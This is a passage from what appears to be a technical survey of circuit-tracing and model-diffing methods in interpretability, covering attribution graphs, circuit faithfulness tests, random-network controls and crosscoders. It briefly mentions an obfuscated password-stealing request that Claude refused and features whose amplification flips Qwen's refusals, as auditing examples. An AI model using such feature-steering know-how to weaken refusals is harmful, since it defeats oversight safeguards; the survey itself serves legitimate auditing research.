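The researchers keep the nodes that account for roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This usually removes about nine nodes in ten and leaves one edge in 500. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers group related features into "supernodes" by hand because they found no automatic method that did this well enough.

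### The Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues grouped the important features for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" under labels such as "Dallas", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "say" features make a particular word or type of word more likely to come next. In the graph, one branch runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital", and the two meet at "say Austin". The labels are approximate. For example, one of the Texas features is most active on text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this prompt.

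The researchers settled the labels and groups before testing them on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, "say a capital" weakened and Texas hardly changed. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. These selective effects are more informative than a fall in the probability of "Austin", which almost any damage to the model might cause.

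Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but the replacement features had to be stronger. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into a circuit that was handling states.

These tests have two limits. First, the researchers often had to push features to a negative multiple of their normal value, because setting them to zero did too little. Ameisen and colleagues think the features capture only part of each mechanism. Second, with attention held fixed, suppressing a feature is almost certain to weaken the features it feeds directly, because the researchers calculated the edges between them from the same weights that carry the effect. The informative results are the effects further downstream, especially on the model's answer. Here the answers changed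 as expected from the graph, which supports the claim that the Texas step contributes to "Austin", though the direct route from Dallas contributes too.

### How often the graphs are right

Ameisen and colleagues also tested edges in bulk. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly. When they disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. An edge between nearby features is therefore more reliable than a long chain.

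Error terms can stop researchers from tracing a chain all the way back to the prompt. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small model completes with "telephone", features and tokens accounted for 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes, but researchers could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt. The method did much worse on a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Claude refused the request, but the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. An auditor would want a graph to work on this kind of prompt, but transcoders reconstruct it poorly because it is so unlike their training text.

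A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features were suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

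Given all this, the researchers' estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts seems plausible, though it is an informal judgement and they say it is hard to quantify. Lindsey and colleagues add that their published cases are successes, selected partly by what their tools can detect, and that each captures only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Why one graph is not a map

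A local circuit describes how features interact on one prompt. A global circuit would describe connections that hold on any prompt, which is what an atlas needs. Ameisen and colleagues call the global version the "North Star" of circuit research and acknowledge that their graphs are only local. A graph's error terms, its attention patterns and the choice of which edges to prune all come from a single run of the model.

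Part of each connection does not depend on the prompt. For features that communicate directly through the residual stream, the weight is the match between the source's decoders and the target's encoder:

$$V_{st} = \Big( \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell} \Big) \cdot e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what the source adds at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the pattern the target responds to, and the sum covers the layers between them. A map made by calculating this weight for every pair would include interference, meaning large weights between unrelated features that arise because the residual stream is crowded. These weights do nothing if the two features are never active together. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They then checked a sample of 1,000 features on about 150 million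 tokens of text. Even among the largest one in a million weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active at the same time.

One remedy is to adjust each weight by how often the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]} \, V_{st}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over a sample of text. A pair that is never active together gets an adjusted weight of zero. This adjustment made the list for the game feature much easier to understand, but it also deletes some connections that matter. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two never appear together, so the connection between them is lost. A feature that reliably blocked refusals could disappear from the map in this way. The adjusted map also depends on the sample of text, so it summarises the model's behaviour on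 that text and is not a property of the model alone.

Combining graphs from many prompts poses a related difficulty, because similar steps can involve different features. The researchers found twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve.

The researchers got their best global result on addition, where they could list every case, the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they kept only the features that were active on at least ten of these sums, most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for the numbers being added feed "lookup" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these feed features for answers ending in 5. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final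 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The sums also revealed errors in the labels, such as a "6 + 9" feature that the researchers, going by examples of text alone, had mistaken for one that represents sums ending in 5. Such mistakes would be harder to catch with deception or refusal, because nobody can list every case.

### Explaining attention

Holding attention fixed also means that the original graph doesn't show why the model draws on one earlier word and not another. When Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph only traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

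Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap. An attention layer contains many heads, each with its own attention pattern. For every pair of positions, a head computes a score by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from an earlier one. If both positions are written as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

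$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i \, b_j \, (u_i^{\top} W u_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the query and key positions, $u_i$ and $u_j$ are their directions, and $W$ is the head's comparison matrix. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention to that position.

In the Aunt Sally case, certain heads first connect "Sally" to the title before it, which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features inside those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. For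 the exam question, they found "correct answer" features on 1945 and could change the model's choice by moving those features to another option.

To get this added detail, Kamath and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder at every layer instead of transcoders, so the paths through the feed-forward blocks are no longer linear and an explanation may apply only to the prompt it came from. The method also makes it easier to explain why a head attended to one position than why it did not attend to the others. It therefore improves the local graphs but does little to join them into a global map.

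Others have worked on the same gap. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, supports "complete replacement models" from the research group OpenMOSS, which add readable attention units to transcoders. Graphs built with these models are available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits the space in which heads compare queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, such as one for categories of meaning.

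### Tracing through neurons

Researchers outside Anthropic can make attribution graphs for open models with the software from Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers at several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

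Tracing through the model's own neurons avoids that cost, and the reconstruction errors too. Arora and colleagues tested it on subject-verb agreement, for instance whether a model continues "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" or "has". They held every neuron outside a proposed circuit at its average value and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

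where $m$ is the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs, for the circuit alone ($C$), the full model ($M$), and a model with all the neurons held at their averages ($\varnothing$). A perfect circuit scores 1. They also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping everything else, where the ideal score is 0.

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both tests and were about as small as circuits made from sparse autoencoder features. Two choices led to these results. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward block, where the contributions of all the neurons are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before that point, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a more accurate method, RelP, to estimate each neuron's effect. Like Anthropic's method, RelP holds attention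 patterns fixed.

Describing the circuit by its connections took far more parts than describing it by its neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

They then repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama. The method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups like those in Claude, but they knew the Claude result when they chose, so the match is less persuasive than the interventions that followed. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, and suppressing the Texas group made it name the capitals of other states. Steering the sixth group, for the concept of a state, did not change the top answer. Varying one "say a capital"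 neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state itself in most of 50 similar questions, so at least one unit had the same role on many prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison set the weaker neurons to zero instead of tracing effects through all of them. Their own benchmark shows that neurons are a serious option, but it compares them only with sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether neurons or cross-layer transcoders give the better graph.

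### Training a model to have small circuits

Both methods start from a finished model whose parts are densely connected. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained models to have few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

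The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks that each required choosing between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model's error below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit from the full model badly damaged performance.

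One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 units and 9 connections. A neuron in the first feed-forward block detects any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the next token. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. A researcher could perhaps read such a circuit directly from the weights without first choosing a task, and attribution graphs lack this kind of global description.

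Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and tests whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute the average, and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. Both changes caused the model to make mistakes. The long list also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, so the explanation predicted a failure outside the model it came from. But the bracket circuit is harder to separate from the rest of the network. Its six main channels have 283 connections to other parts of the network, and the simplified account leaves out further components that have another 1,217 connections.

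Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the approach to produce a frontier model. To partly get around this, they trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. They suggest building a bridged model for a narrow but important area, such as deception or refusal, but have so far tried bridges only on small coding models.

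*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, but that this was not true of ordinary models, including the small Pythia-70M. Overseers have to audit ordinary models, and nobody can yet compile a global map of one by explaining each of its weights.

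## How can a circuit explanation be wrong?

A circuit explanation claims that a small part of a model does a particular job, and that researchers can ignore the rest of the model when they explain how. This claim can be wrong even when every unit in the circuit has an accurate label. The mistakes below can affect circuits built from any kind of unit, so they add to the problems caused by unstable dictionaries and by error terms in attribution graphs.

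### Three tests of a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In their example, Mary and John go to a store, and the model should complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

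They then proposed three tests, which researchers still use. The first is faithfulness, or how well the circuit performs without the rest of the model. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, and let $F(C)$ be the gap after researchers ablate every head outside the circuit $C$. In a faithful circuit, this difference is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

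The circuit's gap was 0.46 smaller than the full model's gap of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. But it also relied on the feed-forward blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running, and the model cannot do the task without the later blocks.

A circuit is complete if it and the full model still perform alike after both lose the same heads. For every group of heads $K$ in the circuit, this difference should be small:

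$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If it is large, the model has some way of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. A circuit is minimal if every head in it matters. For each head $v$, there should be some group $K$ (possibly empty) such that removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test completeness only on a sample. The circuit did well when they removed random groups or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the most damaging groups, they found differences of up to 3.09, most of the original gap. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1 per cent.

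Faithfulness is the easiest of the three to achieve. A simpler circuit that left out several of the less obvious kinds of head came within 0.1 of the full model's score, but removing random groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), automatic methods still generally look for the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness target, usually at least 80 per cent. They do not usually check for completeness.

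### Redundant parts

A small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how a faithful circuit can leave out half of a mechanism. A model receives an input $X$ that is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the model outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. To ablate a unit, a researcher sets it to 0. When $X$ is 1, the results are:

| Units ablated | Output |
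|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

Suppose a model uses two units, A and B, and either one is enough to produce the behavior being studied. Ablating one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters. A search for faithful circuits would find three that are perfectly faithful: A alone, B alone, and both together. A researcher who preferred small circuits would then rule out the only one that includes everything the model uses.

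The completeness test reveals the mistake. If the proposed circuit contains only A and a researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit outputs 0 but the model still outputs 1. An interchange intervention can also reveal it. In this test, a researcher gives a unit the value it would have on a different input, as in the swap of Texas for California. If $X$ is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units correctly predicts the result of every such intervention.

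Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2. They ablated all the name mover heads at once, expecting the model to fail, but the gap between the names fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over. Four of the eight backup heads they examined had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. They suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Other researchers have since described the same effect and called it the "hydra effect".

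Redundancy usually makes individual entries wrong, and researchers can correct those by ablating groups of units. This is harder in large models, where a backup may work only in some contexts and nobody knows in advance which units to ablate together. Redundancy affects the whole map if its makers used single ablations to decide what to include. An auditor also shouldn't conclude that a feature is irrelevant to a behaviour just because the behaviour survives without it.

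### The choice of ablation

To ablate a head, a researcher replaces its output with something else, such as zeros, the head's average activation, or its activation on another prompt. They also decide whether to replace the whole output or only what the head sends to particular later parts of the model, and whether to do so at every token. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

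They then rescored the circuit for Mary and John with different combinations. The original score was 87 per cent, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, or below zero, meaning it favoured the wrong one. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore score well on average and still behave differently from the model on many prompts.

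Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer to show why the ablation method matters. Its makers had compiled a known program into its weights, so the correct circuit was known. The model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections matters only because it carries each token's position to a later head. Replacing that signal with zeros destroys the position information, so the connection seems essential, but replacing it with the signal from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both, so the connection seems unnecessary. Miller and colleagues tested three automatic search methods against the circuit that matched each method's type of ablation, and all three found it perfectly.

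On this view, the different scores measure different things. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit includes the mechanism that makes GPT-2 produce a name at all. Ablation with averages from similar sentences assumes that GPT-2 will produce a name and tests how it selects between the names. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers describe their ablation method exactly and say which task they expect the circuit to perform.

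*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit of 67 heads plus the late feed-forward blocks, and tests it by replacing the output of all other heads at the final position. When the replacement values were averages over natural text, the circuit lost all of the model's performance, and the margin for the answer fell from 1.13 in the intact model to below zero.

Researchers have since proposed stronger guarantees. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), they look for circuits that provably stay close to the model over a continuous range of inputs, and not only on the examples they tested:

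$$\|f_C(z \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the range}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $f_C$ is the circuit, $\alpha$ is the fixed value that replaces everything outside the circuit, and $\delta$ is the largest error allowed. Such a proof shows that a slightly different input cannot break the match, but it holds only for the chosen $\alpha$.

For an atlas, the problem is mainly that this makes entries hard to compare. One entry may have a faithfulness score of 90 per cent and another 60 per cent only because their makers ran the test differently. Using the same method for every entry would solve this, provided each entry states the method.

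### Many explanations for one network

Even when researchers agree on the test, more than one explanation can pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

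The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these 85, the researchers looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions and counted how often the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two searches are incompatible, because they attribute different steps to the network or put the same steps in different places.

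As the network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to about 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

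These counts come from XOR, which has only four cases, too few to narrow down the possible explanations much. A language model has to use the same parts for a vast number of tasks, and the experiment with several gates suggests that this might leave fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. That seems fair, since their larger networks had more explanations.

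Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't single one out either, since many incompatible explanations were equally simple. More interventions can rule some out, as they did in the example with A and B, but all 159 matches had already passed a demanding intervention test. Another reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Two explanations that give the same predictions are equally good for those purposes, although their predictions may differ on untested inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit.

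This problem affects the whole map because it concerns the tests that every entry has to pass. It matters little to an auditor who uses a circuit to decide what to test next, but much more to someone arguing that the map shows the only way the model produces a behaviour.

### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. In interpretability, the equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights.

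In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each dictionary, then used each label to judge whether the right words had been marked in a passage. For the largest model, labels for the random versions scored about as well as those for the trained version. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The labels failed, as they should, on a control model that received random noise in place of each word.

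The labels for the random networks may still be accurate. Text is sparse because most words are rare, and a random network can preserve some of that sparsity. A feature that is active on one particular word can then be labeled accurately even though the network has learned nothing about that word. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to be active on just one or a few words in every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The researchers conclude that a high average label score is not evidence of success, but given this difference, they do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

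The simplest remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. If $B$ is the number of random copies and $r$ is the number that score at least as well as the trained model, then

$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test can take little compute, because for some controls researchers only have to rotate the activations at one layer or assign new random weights to one block.

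Comparing probes on a trained model with probes on random versions of it undermines some findings and supports others. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers still contained the information, but the model may not have computed it there, because much of it was already in the word embeddings. In the later layers of a small Pythia model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places clearly did better than probes on random versions.

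Leaving out the random-network control undermines the overall quality scores that mapmakers use to show that an atlas is good. It matters less for a single entry if someone has changed the entry's feature in the trained model and seen the expected effect on the model's answers. But the control is easy to pass, and an explanation that passes it can still be one of many that fit.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

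Méloux and colleagues used causal abstraction to match algorithms to neurons. Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. A mapping specifies which activations correspond to which variable. Most researchers use linear mappings, in which each variable corresponds to one or more directions in activation space, but causal abstraction also allows more complicated ones.

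Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the definition allows any reversible mapping, any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer has some activation that produces each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for language models.

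The example of Mary and John shows why. If a layer's activations still contain the whole sentence, a powerful enough mapping can compute which name appears twice and then produce activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The test succeeds because the mapping has solved the task, whether or not the network would have solved it that way.

In practice, the mappings succeeded even on networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for choosing between the two names on Pythia models. With non-linear mappings, they reached 100 per cent accuracy on interchange interventions in models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, a complex mapping was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A linear mapping was almost perfect only once the model was fully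 trained.

Linear mappings are therefore the obvious remedy, but they assume that models represent causal variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives that assumption some support. At the time, no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, though small networks trained on artificial tasks had done so. Someone who uses only linear mappings could still miss such a variable if one exists.

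Sutter and colleagues also note that their proof does not guarantee that anyone can learn the mapping from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. Tests on unfamiliar inputs might therefore expose a mapping that performs the computation itself. Ordinary held-out examples were not enough, because mappings on random models scored perfectly on them. Trying the same kind of mapping on a random network is a better check. The problem would undermine a whole map if its makers allowed mappings of any complexity, but it affects current atlases much less because they mostly list neurons and linear directions.

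### Circuits that fail on other prompts

A circuit can pass every test on one set of prompts and fail on others that seem to involve the same task. Rai and colleagues showed that the usual search for a circuit does not reveal when a set of prompts involves several mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, then searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as good as separate circuits for each task. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was faithful on both tasks because it contained much of both mechanisms.

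They then varied the wording, complexity or subject of prompts within a task, and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. But all nine pairs in a task about completing repeated sequences transferred in both directions.

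Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter on each one, then looking for a separate circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses, since two prompts with similar connection scores may not share a mechanism. An atlas entry for a narrow circuit need not be wrong, as long as it is labeled with the prompts it covers. But if many entries are narrow, the atlas will need far more of them, and an auditor will often have prompts that none of them covers.

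The most convincing check is to use a circuit to predict behaviour that nobody has looked for, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted that long lists would cause errors in a model's bracket circuit. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should cause mistakes. When they added a sentence about Mary between the two parts of the example, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

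This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but it doesn't confirm the rest of the circuit. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of the same trick without the circuit. They also found that some heads responded to the second "Mary" in a way their explanation did not cover.

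## Can one map serve many models?

A map describes the model its makers studied, but developers replace their models every few months. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) call the work of training and labelling a new dictionary for each new model a "transparency tax". They note that producing usable labels typically requires processing billions of tokens.

Even if computing power were free, the new map would be hard to compare with the old one. Two dictionaries for the same model differ even when only the random seed changes, and dictionaries for different models differ more. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) paired each feature in one model's dictionary with the feature in another model's dictionary whose activations best matched its own. The median correlation was about 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two dictionaries of a single model. If a feature in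 the old map has no counterpart in the new one, an auditor can't tell whether the model has lost it or the dictionary has missed it.

Anthropic compares the problem to reviewing a software update. A programmer uses a "diff" tool to find the 50 lines of code that changed instead of rereading all million. The equivalent for neural networks, model diffing, requires a set of features that both models share.

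### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool for this. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of two models on the same text and describes both with one sparse code. Each feature $j$ has a single activation $f_j$ but a separate direction in each model. For a base model and the chat model that a developer made from it by fine-tuning, the reconstructions are

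$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature matters in both models, both of its directions should be long. If fine-tuning created the feature, the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should be near zero. A reviewer could therefore list the new features by comparing the two lengths.

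Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this list can be badly wrong. The original crosscoder has a sparsity penalty of

$$\sum_j f_j \left( \|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| \right)$$

Suppose both models represent some concept with a direction of length 1. The penalty on one shared feature is $f(1+1) = 2f$. The total penalty on a feature that exists only in the chat model and a duplicate that exists only in the base model is $f(0+1) + f(1+0)$, which is also $2f$. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature, and if training produces the pair instead, a concept the base model already had looks new in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling, and they found such pairs with identical directions. They also describe complete shrinkage, in which a concept is present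 in the base model but weaker there. The penalty can then reduce its base direction to zero, and the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

To detect both problems, they measured how well a supposedly new feature could explain the base model's activations if they rescaled it freely:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \left\| \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \right\|^2$$

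They then divided this by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed this test. A crosscoder using BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text, largely avoided both problems. Its chat-only features included several for refusing different kinds of request and one for false statements by the user.

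Even the better crosscoder missed much of what had changed. When Minder and colleagues used its features to turn base activations into chat activations, they closed 59 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions over full responses. They closed slightly more by transferring only the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. An auditor who read only the features would therefore have missed whatever caused the other two-fifths or so of the gap.

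### Comparing unrelated models

A new release often has a different architecture from its predecessors, so auditors also need to compare models that do not descend from one another. Crosscoders tend to favour shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the loss more than one that helps reconstruct only one. The features they find that are exclusive to one model are often hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be polysemantic and active on a large share of the text.

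In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model and prevented those features from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something close to propaganda when they amplified the feature and a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Comparing another pair of models, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known to look for.

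They also say that most features in the reserved parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five of their training runs, American exceptionalism in four, and some narrower political features in only two or three. They recommend using the method to screen for differences that other tests can then check. A feature exclusive to Qwen also shows only that Llama has no matching direction for the concept, and Llama may still have the concept.

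A crosscoder of this kind covers two models. A third model requires new training, and the new features don't correspond to the old ones.

### A reference panel

The atlas of Wu and Che extends the shared dictionary to a panel of four models and keeps it fixed when a fifth arrives. An encoder $E$ reads the activations of all four panel models on a piece of text and produces one sparse code, from which each model's own decoder $D_i$ reconstructs its activations:

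$$z(x) = E\big(h_1(x), h_2(x), h_3(x), h_4(x)\big), \qquad \hat{h}_i(x) = D_i \, z(x)$$

Training minimises the sum of the four models' FVUs, the share of variation that each reconstruction misses. To add a target model with activations $h_\star$, Wu and Che leave the encoder alone and fit one new linear decoder:

$$\min_{D_\star} \; \text{FVU}\big(h_\star(x), \; D_\star z(x)\big)$$

The length of each column of $D_\star$ then indicates how strongly the target uses that feature. Whatever the decoder cannot reconstruct is the residual, and a second, smaller sparse dictionary describes it:

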